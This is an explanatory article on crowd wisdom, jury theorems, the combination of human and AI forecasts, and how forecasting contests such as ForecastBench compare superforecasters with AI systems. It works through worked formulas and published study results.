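# Human Collective Intelligence and Advanced AI in the Long Run

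## How groups of people come to know more than their members

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or make accurate judgments. The members may discuss a question with each other, or they may never meet and have someone else average their answers. Until recently, well-organised groups of people were the best judges available for some questions, including how political and economic events would turn out.

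AI systems have caught up, or nearly, with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the institute last collected the humans' forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated since. In a separate contest over the summer, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI entrants, but by a margin that chance could easily produce (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

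Suppose a foreign ministry wants to know how likely a ceasefire is to last until spring, and an AI system answers such questions as well as the best human crowd. This raises the questions of whether the crowd is still worth asking and whether that affects who runs the world a few decades later. In moving from the first question to the second, it is easy to confuse three issues: who is more accurate, whether people still improve the joint result once the AI's answer is available (which they may do even if they are the weaker judges), and who decides. Subordination, meaning a lasting condition in which humans cannot make their decisions about their own future prevail over those of AI systems, concerns who decides, so accuracy scores do not measure it.

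The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, and the specialised products companies build on them. Experiments on human-AI teams also use narrower software, such as programs that read medical images. Arguments about the long run concern systems that do not exist yet and would outdo people at nearly everything.

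### Averaging separate judgments

Researchers use "collective intelligence" in two senses, both described in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024). In the first, often called the wisdom of crowds, people judge independently and a rule combines their answers. In the second, people work together, and the result emerges as they respond to one another. The boundary is blurred in practice, but the two work by different mechanisms, and the mathematical theory of the first is much better developed.

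The standard example is a county fair where about eight hundred people guessed the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton found that the median guess, 1,207 pounds, was within 1% of the true weight (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019, *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*). No guesser needed to be an expert, because some guessed too high and others too low, and the errors largely cancelled.

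How much they cancel follows from an identity that the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. Measure every error as a squared distance. Then

crowd error = average individual error − spread of the guesses,

where the crowd's answer is the mean of the guesses, and the spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from that mean. Take three people who guess 60, 80 and 100 when the true value is 90. Their mean is 80, so the crowd error is 10², or 100. The individual errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 366.7. The squared distances from the mean are 400, 0 and 400, which average 266.7. And 366.7 − 266.7 = 100. The proof takes one line: split each person's miss into the distance from guess to mean and the distance from mean to truth, square, and average. The cross term vanishes because distances from a mean sum to zero.

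Page's *Leveraging Diversity* gives the figures for the crowd that guessed the weight of Galton's ox. The average squared error of the individual guesses was 2,956.0 and their variance was 2,955.4, which leaves a squared error of 0.6 for the crowd's average guess. A typical guesser was therefore wrong by about 54 pounds, while the average guess was wrong by less than one pound.

The theorem is true of any set of numbers. It guarantees that the crowd's error is smaller than the average error of its members whenever they disagree, but not that the crowd beats its best member. In the example, the people who guessed 80 and 100 did exactly as well as the crowd. More disagreement does not automatically help either. If the guesses are instead 40, 80 and 120, the spread quadruples to 1,066.7, but the average individual error rises to 1,166.7 and the crowd's error stays at 100. *The Robustness of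 the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) correctly states that if two groups have the same average individual error, the more diverse group has the more accurate mean.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) goes further and objects to treating ability and diversity as equally important. Diversity is useful to a group whose members already know something, but the algebra shows that it does not guarantee accuracy as ability does. If every member's error shrinks to zero, the crowd's error must too, whereas if the spread of their estimates grows without limit, the crowd's error may or may not shrink, because average individual error has to grow at least as fast as the spread.

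### Voting, and why independence matters

The classic result for yes-or-no questions is older, a theorem about majority votes published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes its assumptions about voters' competence and independence. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, above one half, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a larger jury (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more often right than a smaller one, and its reliability approaches certainty as it grows.

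Adding voters can greatly improve a majority's accuracy. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a three-person jury is right about 65% of the time, compared with about 75% for a jury of eleven and 98% for a jury of 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, so the best jury would have a single member. The majority of a jury of 101 such voters would be right about 2% of the time.

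Real voters read the same newspapers and went to similar schools. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption notoriously violated, and their later survey, *Jury Theorems* (2019), argues that it is also in tension with the competence assumption. Suppose the evidence available to everyone is misleading one time in ten. Across all cases, the votes are not independent, because misleading evidence leads everyone wrong together. Taking the evidence as given restores independence, but then competence fails in the misleading cases, where each voter is more likely wrong than right. Either way, even a huge electorate gets only about nine cases in ten right. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups is an artifact of unjustified premises, but that the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable still holds.

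### The limit set by shared errors

The same limit applies to averages, and here one can write it down exactly. Let each person's error have variance s² (the average squared size of the error, once any bias common to everyone is set aside), and let c be the correlation between the errors of any two people. Zero means that one person's error carries no information about another's; one means that they always err together. The variance of an average of n people is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n²:

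[n·s² + n(n − 1)·c·s²] / n² = s²[c + (1 − c)/n].

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero and the first does not change, so the error variance never falls below cs², however many people join. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten people's estimates reduces the variance to 37% of one person's, a hundred to 30.7%, and a thousand to 30.07%. An infinite crowd with this correlation would have the same error variance as between three and four independent people. Any bias that the whole crowd shares adds to this error, and averaging does not reduce it.

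In *Calorie Estimation From Pictures of Food*, participants guessed the calories in photographed dishes, and the average of ten people's guesses was no less accurate than the average of a thousand. This is presumably because people misjudge a dish such as a green tea cake in much the same way, so averaging more guesses does not remove the error.

Recruiting people who err differently improves a crowd's judgment more than recruiting extra people. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* compared crowds of people who judged analytically, crowds who judged by intuition, and mixtures of the two. In one of its studies, a single analytical judge missed by 31.6 units on average, and a crowd of thirty missed by 27.2. A single intuitive judge did worse, missing by 39.5. But adding intuitive judges to analytical ones reduced the error because the two groups made different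 mistakes. A mixed crowd of two missed by 24.8, less than the thirty analysts, and a mixed crowd of thirty missed by 19.8.

Asking one person repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking different people. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, had people estimate how many asterisks had flashed on a screen. Averaging one person's repeated estimates helped somewhat, and averaging different people's estimates helped more. After practice with feedback, participants became accurate and gave nearly the same answer every time, and averaging one person's estimates no longer helped. Repeated runs of a single AI system could have the same problem.

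The broadest test of how well ordinary crowds perform is by Simoiu and colleagues, who collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, from dog breeds to election results. The crowd's answer ranked at only about the 65th percentile of individual answers on a single question, but at about the 85th percentile over a whole subject area. The crowd ranked higher over a subject area because it was more consistent than individuals. Somebody nearly always beats the crowd on a given question, but the same person seldom does so on twenty questions in a row. Simoiu and colleagues also let some participants see the crowd's running answer before giving their own, and those crowds did worse because seeing the consensus raises c.

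### Groups that interact

People who confer lose their independence, but they can do things that averaging cannot, such as spot a flaw in someone else's reasoning or divide up the work. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects older experiments, in most of which groups outperformed individuals. In a 1938 study by Thorndike, groups beat individuals at completing vocabulary items, finishing limericks and solving crosswords, but not at composing them. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups did better than individuals at a version of twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs.

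Comparing a group with one person picked at random slightly overstates the benefit of working together. Four people can solve a puzzle whenever the ablest of them can, so the group's better result proves little about collaboration. Shaw's 1932 experiment provides stronger evidence. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. People are better at catching other people's errors than their own, and working in a group lets them check each other's ideas.

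People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single score for general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies of whether groups have such a score too, with 699 people in 192 groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources, and then played checkers against a computer. One statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores across tasks, about as much as the corresponding factor does in individual tests. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five, the factor accounted for 44%.

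A group's score on the common factor correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers (where 1 is a perfect match), while the average intelligence of its members correlated at only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking. Woolley and colleagues measured how members shared the talking but did not control it, so sharing it more equally may be a sign of a good group rather than a cause.

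Other researchers have questioned this result. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some participants had hardly tried. Low effort alone would make scores correlate across tasks, because a group that does not try does badly on all of them. *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* reports no common factor among groups who worked through a text-based online tool, but *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports one that explained 41% of the variation in the same kind of setting.

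In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed the replications up to 2019. Every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors to reproduce the collective intelligence factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least partly. Pooling eight samples, they put the correlation between the factor and performance on a further task at 0.26, half what the original study found for checkers. The finding that members' intelligence hardly matters rested on five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses had together put the correlation between members' intelligence and group performance at 0.28.

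In reply, Riedl, Kim, Woolley and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the group collaborated predicted this factor best and individual skill came second, which suggests that members' ability does matter. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from the same research team and used the same set of online tests. Their own experiment favoured two factors over one, but it included only 29 groups and so is weak evidence. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the 1,356 groups and found that a model with three components (collective memory, attention and reasoning) fitted the data better than the alternatives they tried.

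It is therefore unproven that groups have a general intelligence. Too much of the support comes from one circle of researchers and one battery of tests. The evidence is much stronger for the weaker claim that the way people work together affects how well they do, and most of the later questions about human-AI teams require only this claim.

Averaging also works well when combined with discussion. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first wrote down estimates for eight factual questions, and small groups then debated some of them. The average of a handful of groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the entire crowd. Each group could discard its least plausible estimates, and because the groups did not hear one another, their remaining errors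 stayed fairly independent.

### Forecasts, markets and superforecasters

Probability forecasts are harder to grade than guesses at an ox's weight, because a person who gives a 70% chance of rain is not simply wrong if the day stays dry. The usual solution is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

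Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose the real chance of an event is 70%. A forecaster who reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and any other departure from 70% also raises the expected score. Even forecasters with the best possible information should expect a score above zero when the outcome is uncertain.

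Since the Brier score is a squared error, the diversity prediction theorem applies to it. If two people forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. Their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of their forecasts.

Differences between good forecasters look tiny on this scale. *How well can large language models predict the future*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in an earlier round of the institute's benchmark, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model of the time scored 0.101. A forecaster who always put about 72% on the outcome that happened would get the first score, and one who always put about 68% on it would get the second.

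A prediction market combines forecasts through prices. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays one dollar if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 63 cents, the market's forecast is roughly 63%. A trader who believes the true chance is 75% expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Compared with a plain average, a market gives more weight to people who back their opinions with money, and it pays them to correct the others. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay of November 2026, criticizes markets for covering only a small selection of popular questions and for having rules for settling bets that invite gaming.

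The alternative is to find the best individual forecasters and ask them. Superforecasters are people who have stayed near the top of forecasting tournaments for longer than chance alone would explain. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. ForecastBench uses the median forecast of several superforecasters as its human benchmark, which combines the benefits of choosing good forecasters and of using a crowd. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and needs weeks.

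An AI forecaster produces a forecast far sooner, and the best ones work in a similar way. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. This is a machine crowd, a set of AI systems whose judgments are combined by a rule, and the limit cs² applies to it as it does to a crowd of people. Models trained on much the same text may well share many of their errors.

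## When a less accurate judge still improves a more accurate one

Suppose the foreign ministry's AI system typically misses the true chance of an event by 10 percentage points, and its crowd of human forecasters misses by 20. On four questions, the AI's errors are +10, +10, −10 and −10, and the crowd's are +20, −20, +20 and −20. If the ministry may use only one source, it should use the AI. But if it combines the two forecasts, giving the AI 80% of the weight and the crowd 20%, the errors become +12, +4, −4 and −12. The average squared error falls from 100 for the AI alone to 80, even though the combined forecast is slightly worse than the AI's on two of the four questions.

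The crowd improves the AI's judgments because the direction of its errors is unrelated to the direction of the AI's. The size of the improvement depends on how much less accurate the crowd is and how often the two err in the same direction.

### Two measures of what a source is worth

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, separate two quantities that people often confuse. Let g be the forecast already available, f the forecast from another source, and B the expected Brier score. Then

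replacement advantage of f = B(g) − B(f),

combination value of f = B(g) − the lowest B(g + w(f − g)) over all weights w.

Replacement advantage is the gain from switching from g to f, and combination value is the gain from adding f to g with the best possible weight. A weight of 0 leaves g unchanged, so the combination value cannot be negative. A weight of 1 replaces g with f, so the combination value is also at least as large as the replacement advantage.

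Suppose each event on the ministry's list has a true chance of 70%, so that even perfect forecasts score 0.21 on average. The AI's misses add 0.10², for a score of 0.22, and the crowd's add 0.20², for a score of 0.25. The weighted average scores 0.218. The crowd's replacement advantage is therefore −0.03 and its combination value is +0.002. Here, the epistemic value of human judgment means the combination value, which is what people add when the AI's answer is already available.

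The average squared error from the true probability fell by 20%, but the Brier score fell by less than 1%, because most of the score reflects chance that no forecaster could remove. The algebra below therefore measures errors from the true probability, not from the outcome. Measuring from outcomes would also make forecasters with completely independent errors look correlated, because an unlikely event surprises all of them at once when it happens. In the ministry's case, the apparent correlation would be about 0.9.

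### The two-source formula

Take the typical size of the crowd's error (the square root of its average squared error) as the unit. Let r be the size of the AI's error in that unit, so that r = 0.5 means the AI's misses are half as large. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors, and assume that neither source leans consistently high or low. If the crowd gets weight w and the AI gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the combination is

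(1 − w)²r² + w² + 2w(1 − w)ρr.

Setting the slope with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the crowd:

w = r(r − ρ) / (1 + r² − 2ρr).

Putting this weight back into the first expression leaves an error of r²(1 − ρ²)/(1 + r² − 2ρr). The AI alone had an error of r², so the share of its squared error that the crowd removes is

(r − ρ)² / (1 + r² − 2ρr).

The economists Bates and Granger proposed weights of this kind for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to the review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*. Some cases:

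| AI's error relative to the crowd's (r) | Error correlation (ρ) | Best weight on the crowd | Share of the AI's squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 11% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

Averaging the estimates of two equally accurate judges halves the expected squared error if their errors are independent. When the AI's errors are half the size of the crowd's, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors is enough to remove most of the improvement the crowd would bring if the errors were independent.

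The last row matters most for the long run. With fully independent errors, the share removed is r²/(1 + r²), which is close to r² when r is small. If the AI's errors shrink to a tenth of the crowd's, people remove about 1% of what remains. If they shrink to a hundredth, people remove about 0.01%. This happens even if people stay just as accurate and their errors stay independent of the AI's. Preserving the independence of human judgment slows the decline in its value but cannot stop it if the AI keeps improving and people do not.

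The ministry could instead spend its effort on a second AI system. If the second system is as accurate as the first and their errors correlate at 0.7, the formula gives a reduction of 15%. A crowd with errors twice as large gives a reduction of 20% if its errors are independent of the AI's, but only 4% if they correlate at 0.3.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, applied this tougher standard to image recognition. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, oven and bicycle, gave the same 4,800 images to five neural networks, and compared pairs made up of two humans, two machines, or one of each. A mixed pair could beat two machines even when each machine was more accurate than the human, but only within a fairly narrow range of differences in accuracy. Their model implies that this range would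 be limited even if human and machine errors were entirely uncorrelated.

The formula covers only weighted averages. Sometimes two sources hold separate pieces of evidence, and averaging is the wrong way to combine them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare disease. To put numbers on it, suppose one patient in a thousand has the disease, and a doctor's bedside findings and an AI's reading of the laboratory results each multiply the odds of disease by fifty. Either finding alone raises the probability to about 5%, too low to justify a harsh treatment. If the findings are independent, together they raise it to about 71%, whereas averaging the two estimates would leave it at 5%. In such cases the second source is worth far more than the table indicates, provided that it has evidence the first one lacks.

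### What a negative weight means

When ρ is larger than r, the best weight on the crowd is negative, which means the ministry should adjust the AI's forecast away from the crowd's. Suppose a misleading news report pushes the AI's forecast up by 10 points and the crowd's up by 25. The ministry sees only that the crowd's forecast is well above the AI's. If it knows from experience that the crowd overreacts to the same things that mislead the AI, the gap suggests that the AI's forecast is also too high, and the ministry should set its own estimate below the AI's.

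The less accurate judge gets a negative weight only if it exaggerates an error it shares with the more accurate one. Suppose instead that the same false report moves both forecasts by the same amount, and that their other errors are independent. The covariance of the errors, ρr, is then the variance of the shared part, which cannot exceed the AI's total error variance, r². So ρ is at most r, and the weight is zero or positive. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) uses the same split into shared and independent parts to interpret positive weights when combining measurements in particle physics.

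In theory, the gains from a negative weight can be large. With r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the best weight on the crowd is −0.57, and using it removes 46% of the AI's squared error. But if the ministry has overestimated the correlation and it is really 0.5, the best weight is zero, and a weight of −0.57 almost doubles the AI's squared error. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) find in *Too similar to combine?* that negative weights emerge when forecasts are highly correlated and similarly accurate, which is also when estimates of the weights are very imprecise. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, which Radchenko and colleagues argue has its merits but is not optimal. It still seems the sensible default for a ministry unsure of its correlations.

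### A test in which the machines were the weaker source

Tiwari and colleagues measured both quantities on 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions. Each question already had an external forecast: 2,941 came from prediction markets, 1,513 from forecasting crowds, and 520 from statistical models. Four openly available language models gave their own probabilities. They saw the question, the date and the resolution rules, but could not search for news or see the external forecast.

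The models were poor replacements for the external forecasts. The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, which was 24.94% worse than the external forecasts' 0.0757 after a correction for past over- and underconfidence. Yet combining the external forecasts with all four models lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The researchers fitted the weights for each question using only questions that had already resolved, so the combination did not benefit from hindsight about outcomes. However, the models answered retrospectively and may have already seen some answers. Excluding questions from before their training cutoffs reduces that risk but does not eliminate it.

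The improvement was largest in absolute terms for the economic data series, and among the crowds and markets it was largest for the forecasting platform INFER. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Across the markets and crowds, the combined weight on the models fell from 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Participation is not the same as accuracy, but the pattern is what one would expect if the forecasts of large crowds already included most of the information in the models' forecasts.

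The most useful experiment for designing a joint system gave the models the external forecast before they answered. Their own accuracy improved, but their combination value fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The correlation between their forecasts and the external ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84. A source that is given an existing answer first tends to look better on its own but add less to the combination.

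These results concern machines improving forecasts that came mostly from people, whereas the question about the value of human judgment is whether people can improve the forecasts of a stronger AI. The algebra is the same in both directions, and the study is good evidence that a clearly inferior forecaster can have positive combination value. But the 3.35% figure is specific to these models and crowds, and the algebra doesn't imply that people would be as useful to a superior AI as these models were to the markets. The result is also not entirely secure, because on a separate set of 1,173 later questions the gain was similar in size (0.0023) but its confidence interval included zero.

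### Nobody knows the weights in advance

Combination value assumes the best weight, but the ministry has to estimate that weight from resolved questions. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) notes that estimation increases the combined forecast's variance by the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. In the ministry's example, the difference between the forecasts has a variance of 10² + 20² = 500, and the best weight would reduce the forecast variance by 20, from 100 to 80. If the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.2, estimation adds 0.2² × 500 = 20 to the variance, which cancels the reduction.

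For events with a true chance of 70%, an ordinary regression would need about 110 resolved questions to reduce the standard error of the crowd's weight to 0.2. Only beyond that number could the ministry expect the crowd to improve its forecasts. If the AI improves until it misses by 2 points instead of 10, the best weight on the crowd falls to about 0.01, and the ministry would need more than 50,000 questions to reach the same threshold. So as the AI gets better, the human contribution shrinks and it becomes nearly impossible to learn how to use it.

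One way around this is to take a plain average instead of estimating weights. Wang and colleagues describe the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that a plain average often beats sophisticated weights that should do better in theory. But plain averaging works best when the sources are roughly equal. In the ministry's example, it would raise the average squared error from 100 to 125. With independent errors, it beats the AI alone only if the AI's errors are more than about 58% as large as the crowd's.

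AI systems also change every few months, and weights learned for an old version may not suit a new one. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person deciding how to use an AI of uncertain quality. If the person knew exactly how both judgments related to the truth, any new information in the AI's answer would help. Without that knowledge, an improvement is much harder to guarantee. The person can be sure of one if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not correlate positively with their own. If the errors do correlate positively, an improvement is guaranteed only when the AI is informative enough, and the person's judgment noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation.

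Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a starker result for yes-or-no decisions in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that each judge is calibrated, meaning that exactly 90% of the cases to which it assigns a 90% probability turn out positive. A collaboration rule takes the judges' probabilities and returns a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worst judge, which is a very low bar. Every reliable rule essentially always follows the same judge, except that it may defer to another judge who assigns a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

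A small example shows what goes wrong. A doctor and an AI each assess the same 120 patients:

- Both give 90% to the same 90 patients, all of whom are ill.
- Both give 40% to another ten, of whom eight are ill.
- On the last 20 patients they disagree. The doctor gives 90% to ten of them and the AI gives 40%, and for the other ten it is the other way round. None of the 20 is ill.

Both judges are perfectly calibrated. Each gives 100 of the 120 patients a 90% probability of being ill, and 90 of those are ill. Each gives the other 20 a probability of 40%, and eight of those are ill. If each judge answers yes whenever the probability is above one half, each is correct for 102 patients. Averaging their probabilities, or following whoever is more confident, is correct for only 92, because both rules answer yes for the 20 patients on whom the judges disagree, all of whom are healthy. A hospital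 that had kept records would know that patients are healthy when the judges disagree and usually ill when both forecasts are 40%, so it could be correct for 118.

The theorem concerns guarantees and does not imply that collaboration usually fails. It also depends on scoring yes-or-no decisions. For the same 120 patients, averaging the judges' probabilities improves the Brier score from 0.115 to 0.105. With squared errors, an average can never do worse than the worse of the two judges. Peng and colleagues show that knowing how accurate each judge is is not enough to decide how to combine them. That also requires either independence between the judges or a record of how they behave together.

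People may also combine the answers badly. Amin and colleagues analyse a person who treats an AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. This double counting can make the person's decisions worse, even when the AI is informative. In their model, if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, letting the AI decide alone eventually gives the best results, even where people still have some information that it lacks.

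### When people are worth asking

Human judgment takes time and money, which Brier scores do not measure. Some decisions cannot wait for a crowd, and in others the stake is too small to justify paying for one. Suppose the ministry must decide whether to take precautions. A needless precaution costs some fraction of the stake, omitting a needed one costs the rest, and the fraction is equally likely to be anything between zero and one. The expected loss from acting on a forecast is then half its Brier score times the stake. The crowd's combination value of 0.002 is worth a thousandth of the stake, so a crowd that costs $5,000 per question is worth paying for when the stake exceeds $5 million. Once the AI misses by only 2 points, the stake has to exceed about $2.5 billion.

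These sums treat all questions alike. People may be useless on most questions but valuable on a few, and if the ministry can identify those few beforehand, it can pay for human judgment only on them. One easily collected clue is how confident people are. In the image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, adding people's ratings of their own confidence (low, medium or high) raised the accuracy of mixed pairs from 73.8% to 74.8% on the most distorted pictures, with the rest of the method unchanged.

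Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a more systematic method. They look for groups of cases within which no algorithm in a given class can tell which cases will turn out positive, then check whether human judgments still track the outcome there. If the judgments do, people are adding information that none of those algorithms can supply, and a simple formula fitted to the human judgments within that group will predict its outcomes better than any of the algorithms.

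One test used 500 chest X-rays, which three radiologists and eight leading algorithms checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the performance of the radiologists and the algorithms was statistically indistinguishable. But all eight algorithms classified the same 148 patients (29.6%) as having the condition, and the published rates imply that 42 of them did not have it. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of those 42 but missed the condition in 17 of the 106 who had it.

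Handing these patients to that radiologist would therefore have changed the number of correct answers by just one. The benefit comes from the information that the radiologist's opinion adds. Among the 148, the chance of a collapsed lung was 72% overall, 79% when the radiologist agreed with the algorithms, and 49% when the radiologist disagreed, which might well justify another scan. The comparison favours people in one respect, because the "true" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so any mistake that radiologists tend to share counted as correct.

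In a second test, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, against 72.2% for an algorithm, yet human guesses still carried information about the outcome within every set of cases that the algorithm treated alike. The participants saw the photographs themselves, while the algorithm used only 33 features extracted from each one, such as the number of people and their ages. Human judgment can be valuable because people have information the machine lacks, but that advantage disappears once the machine is given the same information.

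## Forecasting contests between human crowds and AI systems

How much people can add to an AI system's judgment depends partly on how accurate the people and the system each are alone. Forecasting contests are a good way to measure this because nobody yet knows the answers to the questions, such as whether this week's ceasefire will last until spring. Those answers can't be in a language model's training text, whereas an exam may be. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that runs two of the contests below, adds that question writers can keep making the questions harder, so the test stays difficult as forecasters improve.

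To avoid waiting for events, researchers sometimes test a system on questions that have already resolved, while trying to hide the outcomes from it. These backtests are prone to leaks, because a web search may return an article that mentions the outcome, or the model may have learned it in training. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work well. In a review of the field up to May 2026, Metaculus cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were given this instruction. One backtested system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against a superforecaster median of 0.111, but its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. They also ran a live test, but it had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters. Metaculus therefore distrusted claims of parity based on backtests.

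Live contests avoid these leaks, but organisers have to wait for the events. Most questions therefore resolve within weeks or months, and people and machines may answer only a hundred or so of the same questions each season.

### A crowd on each side

A forecaster's hit rate means little on its own, because anyone can correctly predict that the sun will rise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that one can only compare forecasters with each other. A contest must either give everyone the same questions or adjust for differences in difficulty.

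The human forecast in these contests is usually the median of a group's forecasts. A reader of earlier results from the Forecasting Research Institute objected that it was unfair to compare a single model with a crowd of superforecasters. That objection is much weaker now because the strongest AI entrants also combine several forecasts, as did 86% of the winners in Metaculus's fall 2025 bot tournament.

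Professional forecasters use AI for research, and one at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's system like another professional who helps him. The recent contests therefore compare AI working alone with people who have some AI help.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

Each round of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, has 500 yes-or-no questions, split evenly between dataset questions and market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from templates and regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters see the price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers are due. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill in some ways.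 Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data, which language models do well, while market questions often require judgment about a one-off event.

The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. According to an independent reanalysis by Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved by August 2026. The two kinds of question count equally in the overall score, so those 57 market questions determine half of the human result.

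The newest AI systems have not answered any of the questions the superforecasters did. Comparing raw Brier scores would favor whoever had easier questions, so the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a squared error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03, where lower is better.

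Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters of known skill did on them. This lets it compare forecasters who answered different questions. If model A scored 0.05 worse than the superforecasters on the 2024 questions, and model B scored 0.06 better than A on later ones, the estimate puts B 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters. The comparison is valid only if A still forecasts as well as it did in 2024. A model's knowledge goes out of date, and if A's forecasts have become worse, the later questions look harder than they are and B looks better than it is. The institute limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimate a year after their training data ends.

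On this adjusted scale, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi AI's system became the first to rank above them on market questions. Dominus puts its adjusted market score at −0.0220, compared with −0.0173 for the superforecasters, but each figure has a 95% interval about 0.035 wide, roughly seven times the gap between them.

The institute's overall test of Cassi's system against the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value does not establish equal accuracy, because it can also result from too little data, and 57 market questions is a small sample. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with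 AI being ahead.

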